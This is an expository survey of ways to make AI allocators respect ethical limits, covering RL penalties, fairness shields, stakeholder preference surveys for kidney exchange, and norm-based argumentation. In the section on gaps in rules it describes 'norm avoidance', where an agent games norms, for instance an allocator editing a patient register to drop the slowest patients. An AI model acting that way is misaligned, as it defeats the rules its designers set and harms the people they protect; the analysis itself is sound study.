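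A penalty per unit of shortfall solves the problem of scale. Agent 2 is 5 units short at (80, 40), so a penalty of more than 2 per unit is enough to deter it, and remains enough when everything is multiplied by ten. The penalty still fails if the gain from breaking the rule grows relative to the shortfall.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) shows the same threshold in a learning agent. The researchers used Craftax, a survival game, and forbade agents to kill harmless animals, which are easy food. By their estimate, a kill is worth about 2.5 points of return. Agents with no penalty killed in 95% of episodes (complete plays of the game). A penalty of 10 points reduced this to 1%. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty was worth only 1 point, and agents killed in 76% of episodes.

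For some problems, a designer can work out a sufficient penalty in advance. This is the idea of *ethical embedding*, associated with Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar. Each policy gets two scores, one for the task and one for ethics, and the designer looks for a weight on the ethical score that makes every best policy a compliant one. For each policy that breaks the rule, the weight must exceed

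(task score of that policy − task score of the best compliant policy) / (ethical score lost by breaking the rule).

In the three-good example, suppose the ethical score falls by 1 for each agent below 45. The best compliant allocation has a task score of 110, and only (80, 40) beats it, so the weight must exceed (120 − 110)/1 = 10. Randomising doesn't change this threshold, because a coin toss between the two allocations halves both the gain in task score and the expected loss in ethical score, so their ratio is still 10.

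The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- at least one policy complies fully;
- the designer knows the environment well enough to work out both scores;
- the ethical score registers every breach;
- the ratio has an upper limit, which finitely many states and actions ensure, because otherwise ever smaller breaches might bring the same gain;
- the agent actually learns a best policy.

A correct weight removes the incentive to break the rule, but training can still go wrong, as it did for two of the three algorithms in the crop-harvesting test.

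### A penalty that adjusts itself

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, let the training process find the weight. Their rule sets a minimum for *Jain's fairness index*, which measures how evenly n agents share the work:

(total work)² / (n × the sum of each agent's work squared).

The index is 1 when all n agents do the same amount of work and 1/n when one agent does everything. Three agents that complete 4, 1 and 1 tasks score 36/(3 × 18), or 0.67.

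The weight on the penalty starts at 0. During training, the program repeatedly estimates how far the index falls short of the floor and adds a hundredth of that shortfall to the weight. If the index is above the floor, the weight comes down. It can't go below 0 or above 20.

Ekpo and colleagues tested their method in a simulated resuscitation, in which three agents with different skills fetch equipment, compress the patient's chest and give rescue breaths. They compared the method with an ordinary algorithm, QMIX, with and without a fixed penalty. Each row averages five training runs.

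| Method | Episodes with the task completed | Final weight | Mean Jain's index | Episodes reported to meet the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 0 | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 87% | 10 | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 90% | 30 | 0.47 | – |
| Floor of 0.55 | 93% | 3.6 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Floor of 0.65 | 90% | 5.6 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Floor of 0.75 | 90% | 7.4 | 0.67 | 99% |
| Floor of 0.85 | 86% | 20.0 | 0.93 | 99% |

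Without a penalty, one agent did almost all the work. The adaptive method spread the work more evenly, and the team still completed the task about as often. However, the improvement over the fixed penalties was statistically significant only for the floors of 0.65 and 0.85.

The last column is hard to believe. If 99% of episodes reached an index of 0.75, the mean would have to be at least 0.74, but it was 0.67. The row for 0.65 has a milder version of the same problem. At the floor of 0.85, the weight ended at its maximum of 20 in every run. The weight rises only while the index is below the floor, so the agents probably kept missing the floor during much of training.

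It is also unclear how much adjusting the weight contributed. A fixed weight of 30 produced an index of only 0.47, even though it is heavier than any weight the adaptive method may use. The two penalties presumably differ in some other way, and the experiment doesn't separate that difference from the effect of adjusting the weight.

### Rules that hold only on average

Ekpo and colleagues consider it intractable to enforce the floor at every step, so their constraint applies to an average over time and over episodes. A surplus in one episode can therefore offset a shortfall in another. For example, three agents could share the work equally in five of eight episodes and leave it all to one agent in the other three. Without the extra weight on early steps, the average index would be (5 × 1 + 3 × ⅓)/8 = 0.75, which meets a floor of 0.75.

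A rule can hold on average but be broken in every outcome. The coin toss for good 1 gives each agent an expected utility above the floor of 45, but at least one agent ends up below 45 whichever way the coin falls.

Singh and colleagues train agents to keep a rule within each episode by applying it to each episode's totals before averaging across episodes. Suppose the limit is one kill per episode. At the end of an episode, the agent gets credit for its game score, minus 1 point per kill, if it stayed within the limit, and almost no credit if it went over. Episodes with few kills can't compensate for episodes with too many, because each has its own total. The agent also sees its running totals, since whether another kill would exceed the limit depends on how many it has already made. No fixed weight can express such a limit, because it would subtract the same amount for the second kill as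 for the first.

The researchers compared this agent with one trained with an adaptive penalty that targeted an average of half a kill per episode, and another trained with the fixed weight of 0.1. They scored about 2,400 episodes for each agent.

| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
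| Adaptive penalty | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues think the comparison favours the fixed weight because that agent had the higher return. This seems backwards, since the agent got its higher return by killing nearly twice as often, and an agent that kills more will usually have worse bad episodes too. The adaptive penalty is a better comparison because it matched the budgeted agent in return and almost matched it in kills per step. That comparison shows a small but real difference.

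The difference between the two agents was much larger under another rule, which limited how much wood an agent could cut. The agent with the adaptive penalty exceeded the limit by more than one unit in 55% of episodes, compared with 10% for the budgeted agent. A control with the same running totals but an ordinary weighted reward did no better than other weighted agents, so the extra information doesn't explain the result. The study covers one game with three training runs per setting, and one run under the wood rule collapsed.

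When the budget allowed one kill, the agent killed an animal in 56% of episodes. With a budget of zero, agents killed almost no animals, and their mean return was 30.9, compared with 37.1 for agents under no rule.

Some rules only need to hold on average. If a data centre has a monthly power budget, using less power one day makes up for using more on another. But a rule that protects individuals has to hold in every case, because caring for one patient doesn't make up for neglecting another.

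### Shields

A shield is a separate program that checks an agent's decisions at run time and changes those that would lead to a breach. Engineers developed shields for safety. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), for example, uses them to stop simulated cars from hitting other road users. A good shield accounts for later steps. In the three-good example with a floor of 45, it would block giving good 3 to agent 1 at the first step, because no allocation of the other goods could then satisfy the floor.

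*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a series of accept-or-reject decisions, such as those in hiring or lending. The designer sets the number of decisions and the largest permitted gap between two groups' acceptance rates. For each applicant, the shield receives the applicant's group, a classifier's recommendation and the penalty for overriding it, then makes the final decision.

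The designer's computer runs an algorithm that works out the shield's choices backwards from the deadline. It assigns a final tally no penalty if the gap is within the limit and an infinite penalty if it isn't. At each earlier tally, the algorithm considers every applicant who might come next, chooses to follow or override the recommendation based on which has the lower expected penalty, and averages the resulting penalties, weighted by how likely each applicant is. Any choice that could end in an unfair tally has an infinite expected penalty, so the shield never makes it. The computation stays manageable because the algorithm needs only the running counts, not the full history. For a series of 100 decisions, it took about a second.

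The guarantee covers every series of decisions, whatever the classifier recommends. If the designer has misjudged which applicants are likely, the shield may override the classifier more often than necessary, but the final gap stays within the limit. In tests on credit, income, marketing and criminal-justice data, shielded classifiers never broke the limit. Unshielded classifiers broke it in 44% of cases when the limit applied to acceptance rates, and in 65% under *equal opportunity*, which compares acceptance rates only among people who deserve acceptance.

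The shields reduced accuracy by less than 9 percentage points when acceptance rates were allowed to differ by up to 0.1. Enforcing equal opportunity between men and women in the German credit data reduced it by more than 50 points, which would make the classifier useless.

This shield also doesn't account for the number of places available. Rejecting everyone satisfies the rule on acceptance rates, and so does accepting everyone, even if there are only ten jobs. To allocate a fixed number of places, a designer would have to build that limit into the calculation.

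A shield that starts afresh each period can pass the fairness check in every period and still be unfair overall. Suppose that in the first period one person from group A and 99 from group B apply, and nobody gets in. In the second, 99 from A and one from B apply, and everybody gets in. The two groups have equal acceptance rates in each period, but their overall rates are 99% for A and 1% for B. Cano and colleagues give a general form of this example and propose a dynamic shield, which uses the whole history to plan each new period. It kept the cumulative gap between the groups within the limit in all their test runs. But the guarantee holds only if enough people from both groups apply, and where that can't be assumed, the shield stops intervening. When fairness was measured as equal opportunity, the condition held only about half the time.

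These shields tend to do nothing until the limit is near and then override decisions abruptly. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes shields that intervene at random instead. The further the running average drifts from a chosen pivot, the more likely the shield is to flip a decision that would push the average further away.

Suppose two companies have paid for equal shares of an advertising slot, but a program gives it to company A 65% of the time. To bring A's long-run share down to 50%, the shield must flip 15% of all decisions, which is about 23% (0.15/0.65) of the decisions in A's favour. The pivot must be below 50%, because the shield does not intervene when A's average share is at the pivot, and the program would then raise that share again.

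If the program's tendencies stay fixed, the average converges to the target with probability 1. If they change, a strong enough shield can still keep the average within a range in the long run. The short-run guarantee is weaker. With a target of 0.5 and a tolerated range of 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of being outside the range after t decisions is at most 2e^(−t/3200). This bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for about the first 2,200 decisions. Cano and colleagues know that the bound is loose and compute the early probabilities directly. The theorem also assumes that the unshielded rate already lies in the tolerated range, but in one of their main tests the rate is 0.3 and the range is 0.4 to 0.6.

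In runs of 500 decisions on standard datasets, the average final gap between groups was 0.026 with the energy shield, 0.036 with the earlier shield that starts afresh each period, and 0.072 with the dynamic shield. The energy shield changed an average of 24.7 decisions per run, while the dynamic shield changed only 5.9. All three gaps were well within the tolerated 0.15, so the extra changes are worthwhile only if the goal is near equality rather than just compliance with the limit. Because the energy shield acts at random, it also lacks the guarantee for every run that made the first fairness shields attractive.

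### Conflicts, gaps and wrong labels

Critics of rules point out that rules conflict. Pure prohibitions seldom do, because an allocator can satisfy them all by handing out nothing. Guarantees conflict more easily because each one uses up scarce goods. In the three-good example, no allocation can meet a floor of 50 for both agents. Alcaraz (2026) observes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that reasoning from explicit norms often runs into difficulty when every option breaks a norm.

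A designer can avoid conflicts between rules by choosing guarantees that are always compatible. For example, Heidari and colleagues proved that when utilities are additive, everyone can be guaranteed 10/13 of their maximin share. A designer can also rank the rules, but a strict ranking can require extreme actions. If protecting life always comes before privacy, an allocator would have to publish every patient's records to avert one serious danger to life. Drechsler and Plump accept that a total order may be too rigid and suggest thresholds or priorities that depend on context. These would help, but they would also make the policy harder to read, and readability was one of the main reasons for having rules.

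Rules also leave gaps. Some are harmless, because a designer can let a welfare function choose among the options the rules permit. Others are more worrying because they allow what Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*, where an agent games the norms, for example by creating circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. If a rule guarantees an appointment to every registered patient, an allocator that can edit the register might remove the patients who take longest. The designer can forbid this too, but has to think of it first. Penalising the harm itself would cover more of these manoeuvres than listing them, but it would again let the agent trade that harm against other benefits.

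The most serious objection is that a rule fails when the labels it relies on are wrong or missing. Drechsler and Plump concede that a program that forbids manipulation with perfect reliability will still permit a manipulative message if another component has classified it as honest advice. In Singh and colleagues' game, one rule against unprovoked violence considers only distance, so an agent that shoots back at a distant archer breaks it. Fairness shields for equal opportunity require labels for who deserved acceptance, but a bank can eventually get these only for the people it lent to, because it never learns whether those it turned away would have repaid.

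Defenders can answer that optimisers depend on measurements too, and that a utility is usually harder to measure than a yes-or-no fact. Explicit labels are also easier to correct. If the log shows that the program classified a message as honest, a person can read the message and disagree. The bank can't check its labels this way, because it would have to lend to some of the people it now rejects to find out whether the labels are right.

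## Learning priorities from the people affected

A welfare function needs a value for α or w, and conflicting rules need an order of priority. On the third view, these should come from the people affected by the allocation, because designers have no special authority to supply them. Knowing how to program an allocator doesn't make someone an expert on whether a young patient should get a kidney before an old one, and the designer doesn't have to live with the result.

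*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) adds practical reasons for consulting the people affected. They often know more about their own needs than a designer does, and they may reject a system that ignores what they care about. The developers of an algorithm for scheduling Boston's school start times tried to reduce racial disparities, but the city never adopted it because it neglected other things that mattered to the community. Even people who agree that an allocation should be fair and efficient can disagree about how much efficiency to give up for fairness.

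The people affected often have little say in how priorities are set. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) report in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that a committee sets the priority weights in the US-wide kidney exchange, in a way they call opaque and ad hoc. The weighted factors include which hospital registered the patient and whether the patient has ever donated an organ.

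### From comparisons to weights

Few people could say how much weight they give to age, but most can say which of two patients should get a kidney. Researchers therefore usually ask people to compare cases. They first choose the features that may count, then present cases that differ in those features. A program fits a model to the answers, either for each person or for a whole group, and combines the models into a rule.

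If a person's judgements follow an alpha-fair formula, we can estimate their α from the comparisons they make. In the three-good example, they will prefer (45, 65) to (80, 40) only if their α is above 2.07. If they prefer (80, 40), we can offer them a choice between (80, 40) and a hypothetical (60, 50). Choosing (60, 50) would put their α between about 1.6 and 2.07, and further questions would narrow the range.

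When the options are people and not utilities, researchers often use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option i a score pᵢ and assumes that the probability of choosing i over j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers for each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. If a's score is set at 1, the best-fitting scores for b and c are 0.57 and 0.40. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 wins, which is close but not exact, because two adjustable scores usually can't match three observed results. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling all three wouldn't change the predictions.

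### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor. Two patient–donor pairs can swap if each donor is compatible with the other's patient, and three or more pairs can exchange in a cycle. An algorithm looks for a set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and often several sets tie. If pair 1 can swap with pair 2 or pair 3, two patients get kidneys either way, but the patient in either pair 2 or pair 3 goes without.

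Freedman and colleagues used two online surveys to break such ties. In the first, 100 people each named four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The researchers kept the three most popular categories: age (80 responses for, 10 against), health problems linked to behaviour (53 and 5) and other health problems (44 and 9). Having dependants came fourth, with 18 for and 5 against. The question gave age as an example, which probably raised the count for age.

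The researchers then reduced each category to two options. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission, and before diagnosis had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. This produced eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen in comparisons | Score |
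|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The first profile has more than four times the score of the second because people rarely chose anyone else. This doesn't mean they thought saving the first patient was four times as important. If everyone thought one patient had a slightly better claim, that patient would win every comparison and the gap in scores would be enormous.

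The researchers also fitted a model in which each attribute multiplies a patient's score by its own factor. Its numbers imply factors of 0.09 for being 70, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.29 for cancer. The published table appears to attach six of the eight scores to the wrong profiles, since the scores as printed don't match the products of these factors. With the scores reassigned, this model ranks the profiles in the same order as the first model.

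The adapted algorithm first finds the maximum number of transplants, then picks the matching with the highest total score among those that achieve it. It never reduces the number of transplants to favour a patient profile, because survey respondents weren't asked to weigh one patient against two.

The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. The algorithm matched about 62% of patients with or without the survey weights. Each profile had about the same chance of a match without the weights, but when the algorithm used them, it matched the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as the least favoured. The weights mostly affected pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Patients in other pairs had a high chance of a match either way.

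Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, such as 1, 0.999 and 0.998, made little difference. This is reassuring because the order of the scores is easier to interpret than the gaps between them. However, the result depends on using the scores only to break ties. If the allocator could choose one favoured patient over two others, the gaps would matter a great deal.

Nobody has used the study's weights in practice, and Freedman and colleagues advise against doing so. They call their work a proof of concept and want doctors, patients, donors and policymakers to take part in any real version.

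### Sampling views instead of averaging them

Pooling everyone's answers into one set of scores can leave a minority's preferences with no effect on the outcome. Suppose 70% of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients and 30% to the older. An allocator that uses the pooled scores will choose the younger patient every time. If it instead follows the view of one randomly chosen person for each decision, the older patient will receive the kidney about 30% of the time.

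*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) applies this idea to the same survey. The program fits a probability distribution over the weights people put on age, drinking and cancer. Whenever a new patient–donor pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses them to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. As before, the scores only break ties between matchings with the most transplants.

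Freedman measured success by the rank of each recipient's profile, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), in the ordering that the program had drawn for that donation. Over 50 simulations, the median rank was 3.24 with sampling, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three versions matched about 62% of patients. The single-score version matched almost every patient who had the most favoured profile, while the sampling version spread its matches more evenly across profiles.

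The better ranks are weak evidence for sampling, because the algorithm maximised scores from the same draws that Freedman used to judge it. A stronger argument for sampling is that it gives minority views some influence, but it also means that a patient may miss out on a kidney because the program happened to draw an unusual opinion. Someone who thinks a coin toss for good 1 treats both agents fairly may accept this, but someone who looks only at the outcome probably won't.

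### WeBuildAI and food donations

Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving but can leave others with little. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff built models of how they thought the service should decide where to send food. Lee and colleagues kept each person's model separate and used voting to combine the models' results.

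For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings with the *Borda rule*. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Suppose three models rank a shelter first, a school second and a church third, while two rank the school first, the church second and the shelter last. The school wins with 7 points, against 6 for the shelter and 2 for the church, even though three of the five models put the shelter first. The rule tends to favour options that many people find acceptable. Staff see the recommendation with an explanation.

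In tests on historical data, the algorithm distributed donations more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants thought their models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. But Lee and colleagues warn that the way people build a model may influence the beliefs it records.

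These results show that a working organisation can take part in such a process, but a test on past donations doesn't show what would happen in daily use. Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms* describes a platform that suggests recipients partly by how long they have gone without a donation and leaves important decisions to people. This division of labour is similar, but it isn't evidence that stakeholders' models are now used to vote on where the food goes.

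### Ranking compromises between values

An agent may also have to choose between options that serve different values for different people. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) adapts VIKOR, a method for ranking options on several criteria. In the paper's example, a phone app decides who can see that a student called Frank is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank cares most about pleasure and recognition, and Harold about privacy. The app can share their location with everyone, with common friends or only with Frank's mother.

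The app rates how well each option serves each person's pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. Each value also has a weight w that reflects how much the person cares about it. The loss on a value is

w × (best rating − this option's rating) / (best rating − worst rating).

The loss is zero for the option that serves the value best and w for the one that serves it worst. If all options serve it equally, the loss is zero for all of them. S is the sum of an option's losses and R is the largest of them. The method rescales each so that the lowest among the options becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then uses the rescaled numbers to calculate Q = kS + (1 − k)R, with k = 0.5.

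| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | **0.17** |

The app chooses the option with the lowest Q, so it shares the location only with Grace. (If the gap between the two lowest Q values were below a chosen threshold, and the option with the lowest Q weren't also best on both S and R, the app could choose any option whose Q was close enough to the lowest.) The designer still has to choose k. If k were above 0.75, the app would share the location with everyone.

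Ajmeri and colleagues intend R to protect the worst-off person, but it measures the largest loss on any single value. When only Grace can see the location, Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security. His total loss of 5 is more than Harold loses under any option. If the method added up each person's losses before finding the largest, it would select sharing the location with everyone.

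The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. If VIKOR ranks all eight complete allocations of the three goods, with equal weights and k at 0.5, (80, 40) wins with a Q of about 0.06, and (45, 65) comes second with 0.13. If these are the only two options, they tie, because VIKOR measures each loss against the best and worst options available. Agent 1's loss of 35 and agent 2's loss of 25 then both count as the largest possible.

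In simulations with 580 agents, Ajmeri and colleagues compared VIKOR with three other methods: following only the phone owner's preferences, choosing the most restrictive policy, and taking a majority vote. The lowest utility in an interaction averaged −0.57 with VIKOR and −1.14 with the next best method. Average utility was also slightly higher, at 1.31 compared with 1.28 for majority voting. A survey of 58 students supplied the preferences, but the researchers set the utility numbers themselves. The study concerned shared decisions about privacy, so its results may not carry over to dividing scarce goods.

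Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, propose a more general framework in which a program learns a separate model of what each stakeholder wants. For a loan application, the stakeholders are the bank, the applicant and a regulator, and the program can recommend the full loan, a smaller loan or no loan. It predicts the chances of full, partial and no repayment after each action, then uses the stakeholders' models to calculate each one's expected score for that action. For example, if a full loan has a 70% chance of full repayment, 20% of partial repayment and 10% of no repayment, and the bank's model scores these outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the bank's expected score for granting the full loan is 0.8.

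A compromise rule, such as the sum, maximin or the Nash bargaining solution, combines the stakeholders' scores for each action. The framework chooses a rule by testing each one on measures such as profit, accuracy and equal treatment of groups, then computing a weighted average of its results. The user sets the weights, and so decides which measures matter most instead of choosing a rule directly. Like VIKOR, the framework scores each rule relative to the best and worst available, so adding a poor rule could change which one wins.

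Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on loan records and on data about home visits for infants. Rules designed to serve one stakeholder or one objective were often accurate, but they treated people less equally and recommended less varied actions. Better predictions did little to change this. No real bank, applicant or parent took part. The researchers wrote the stakeholders' preferences themselves and added random noise, so the tests show how the framework combines preferences but not whether it can learn them from people.

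### When people change their answers

All these methods assume that a person who answers a question today would answer it the same way next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that appeared every time, with their positions and features reordered. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding those who answered too few questions.

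*Stability* was the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that matched their more frequent choice. It was about 99% for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 90% for the four pairs that truly divided the participants. On those four, people departed from their usual answer about 10% to 14% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 10% to 18%). Answering by coin toss would give a stability of about 59% over the 20 repetitions in the second study. Only five of the 52 people in that study never changed an answer to a repeated question.

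Boerstler and colleagues considered several explanations for the changed answers. Haste seems unlikely, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. On one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes either, because one pair differed in five features and still had a stability of 99%.

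The best explanation was that people changed their minds when the choice was close. The researchers estimated how much weight each person put on each feature and used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43). The study didn't manipulate difficulty, so it doesn't prove that close choices caused the instability. The instability is still a problem for anyone fitting a model, because close choices provide the most information about the point at which a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

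The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people about 74%. Part of the disagreement comes from training on only 60 answers, since models of a simulated person with fixed rules agreed only about 88% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated person never made a mistake, so random errors by real people could explain some of the gap between 80% and 88%.

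Noise of this kind distorts a group's ranking less than its weights. Suppose 63% of people prefer patient a to patient b, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. The survey will find 59% support for a. The order is the same, but the ratio of the scores falls from 1.7 to under 1.5. In the kidney exchange, where only the order matters much, this would usually be harmless. The noise is more worrying when opinion is evenly split. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' pairs, 52.9% of answers favoured the first patient, a lead too small to trust when people changed their answers so often.

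### Separating settled views from noise

Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* that asking people the same question repeatedly makes it more likely that their answers reflect deeply held views rather than passing judgements. For example, if someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time, and the majority of five about 98%. Repetition also identifies people who are evenly split, so an allocator could treat their answers as a tie.

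The evidence that this improves a model is thin. Sheraz and colleagues used data from a repeated kidney survey by the same Duke University group and gave a model of all the participants extra information about how stable each person's answers were. Across three algorithms and two datasets, accuracy rose in four of the six tests, but never by more than about 0.2 percentage points, and in another test it fell by 0.7 percentage points. They call their results somewhat mixed. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of what repeating the questions adds, because a model can get better at predicting people's answers without getting better at identifying which answers they would stand by.

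Repeating questions also demands a lot of participants. Only 29 of the 82 people who joined Boerstler and colleagues' second study answered all 600 questions. Repeating only the difficult questions would ask less of them, since people rarely changed their answers to the easy ones.

### Whose views, and on which questions

The kidney surveys only partly fit the argument for holding them, which is that the people who live with the result should have authority over it. The respondents were online workers with no personal stake in the allocation. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or patients might answer differently. Patients have experience that online workers lack, but they would also have a reason to misreport their views if their answers could move them up the list.

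Designers also keep much of their power. Freedman and colleagues decided to use only three attributes, to represent behaviour by alcohol consumption and to offer no age between 30 and 70. If volunteers outnumber recipient organisations, giving every model one vote will favour the volunteers, so someone must decide how many votes each group gets. Participants could help make these decisions, but someone must first decide whom to invite.

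A settled view can also be unjust. Munindar Singh's *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems* defines a system as ethical relative to a set of value preferences if its outcomes align with them. On this definition, an allocator that neglects a minority is ethical relative to the preferences of a majority that wants the minority neglected. Most respondents to the first kidney survey thought that race should not count, but the selection rule would have admitted any sufficiently popular attribute with more responses for it than against it. Supporters of participation can avoid this by forbidding some attributes in advance. The people affected would then set the priorities only within limits, and those limits would need a justification from outside the survey.

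## Letting agents negotiate or argue their way to an allocation

Someone who wants the largest total and someone who wants the highest minimum will not agree on a formula for allocating good 3, and a survey won't help if the public is split the same way. They might still agree on a procedure for deciding, just as people who disagree about taxes can accept an election result. The fourth view is that an allocation is acceptable when it results from a procedure that gives each side a fair hearing.

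Negotiation or argument is most attractive where no stakeholder has a good claim to decide alone. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, point out that an autonomous device affects its manufacturer, its users and the state whose laws apply to it. If one of them set all the rules, the device would neglect the others' interests. They also don't want to settle moral questions by majority rule, under which two stakeholders could easily outvote the one who stands to be harmed.

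Bargaining can also find allocations that nobody had listed. Suppose agent 1 holds good 1 and agent 2 holds goods 2 and 3, giving them utilities of 45 and 65. Good 3 is worth 35 to agent 1 and 25 to agent 2, so agent 1 could buy it for a payment that both value at 30. Their utilities become 45 + 35 − 30 = 50 and 65 − 25 + 30 = 70. Both agents gain, and both now have at least 50, which no division of the three goods could achieve without a payment. Each agent only had to prefer the deal to no deal, so neither had to compare its utility with the other's.

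How much such an agreement is worth depends on who takes part and on what terms.

### How the Jiminy advisor works

Jiminy is a component that gives moral advice to another program. Alcaraz notes that stakeholders can't be on call whenever a device makes a decision. Each stakeholder therefore supplies its norms in advance. A norm is an if–then rule of one of three types. Definitions state what counts as what, obligations state what ought to happen, and permissions make exceptions to obligations.

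When a decision comes up, the program applies the norms to the known facts and builds arguments. An argument attacks another when their conclusions conflict. Obligations rank below facts, definitions and permissions, and definitions rank below facts. An attack on a higher-ranked argument fails. Two conflicting obligations have the same rank, so each defeats the other.

The program then looks for sets of arguments in which no member defeats another. If an argument outside the set defeats a member, some member must also defeat that argument in return. When several such sets exist and contain conflicting obligations, the stakeholders face a moral dilemma.

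In a short summary of the method, Liao and colleagues give four levels at which the program looks for a way out:

1. It considers each stakeholder's arguments separately and checks whether they conflict.
2. It puts all the arguments together, in case one stakeholder's argument defeats another's.
3. It pools the norms, so that a single argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
4. It applies norms of its own about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation at hand.

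The program stops at the first level without a dilemma and recommends the obligations that remain.

### A dispute over one scanner

Suppose a hospital has one free hour on a scanner. A research company has paid for the hour, and a clinic has a patient with a suspected stroke. The stakeholders have supplied these norms:

| Stakeholder | Norm | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Whoever has paid for the hour should get it | Obligation |
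| Clinic | A patient with a suspected stroke should get the hour | Obligation |
| Clinic | A suspected stroke counts as an emergency | Definition |
| Hospital | In an emergency, the hospital may cancel a paid booking | Permission |

At the first level, the company's norm gives the hour to the company and the clinic's gives it to the patient. Combining the arguments doesn't resolve the conflict, because the two obligations defeat each other. The hospital's permission has no effect yet, since none of the hospital's own norms defines an emergency.

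At the third level, the program can combine the clinic's definition with the hospital's permission to argue that the hospital may cancel the company's booking. This defeats the company's claim, which was the only argument against the patient's claim. The program therefore recommends giving the hour to the patient, and it can cite the hospital's right to cancel as the reason. Nobody has to measure the company's payment and the patient's need on the same scale.

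If the hospital had no such norm, the dilemma would reach the fourth level. There, Jiminy might apply a norm that the clinic takes precedence over the company when a life is at risk. Liao and colleagues assume that these norms are given and that their source depends on the field. The outcome at this level depends on who wrote the norms, much as the result of a welfare function depends on who chose α.

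An earlier version of the method had the same difficulty. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. Under the norms of the parents and the manufacturer, it should not call the police, but under the law's norms it should. The program chooses between the two sets of arguments by comparing the values behind them, using a ranking that puts legality first. One way of comparing them selects calling the police, while another allows either set. The researchers expect certification authorities to supply such rankings. If the program calls the police, it overrides two of the three stakeholders on the basis of an authority's ranking. That may be the right outcome, but it is hard to call it an agreement among the stakeholders.

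The order in which stakeholders submit their norms can also matter. Liao and colleagues warn that a user who writes norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage. In the scanner dispute, suppose the company goes last and adds a permission: "If someone has paid for the hour, the hospital may refuse it to others." Permissions outrank obligations, so this defeats the clinic's obligation at the second level. Nothing then opposes the company's claim, so the program gives the company the hour and stops before the third level, where the hospital's right to cancel would have applied.

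Liao and colleagues make the norms public so that other stakeholders can scrutinise them. Someone at the clinic might well object to the new permission, but they would have to notice its effect before the patient needed the scanner. Requiring everyone to submit at the same time would remove the advantage of going last, but stakeholders with better lawyers would still have an advantage.

The method also covers only situations that stakeholders foresaw, and it can end in a tie. Its authors accept both limits and note that people too sometimes learn only afterwards that they acted wrongly.

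### Robots that negotiate over a lift

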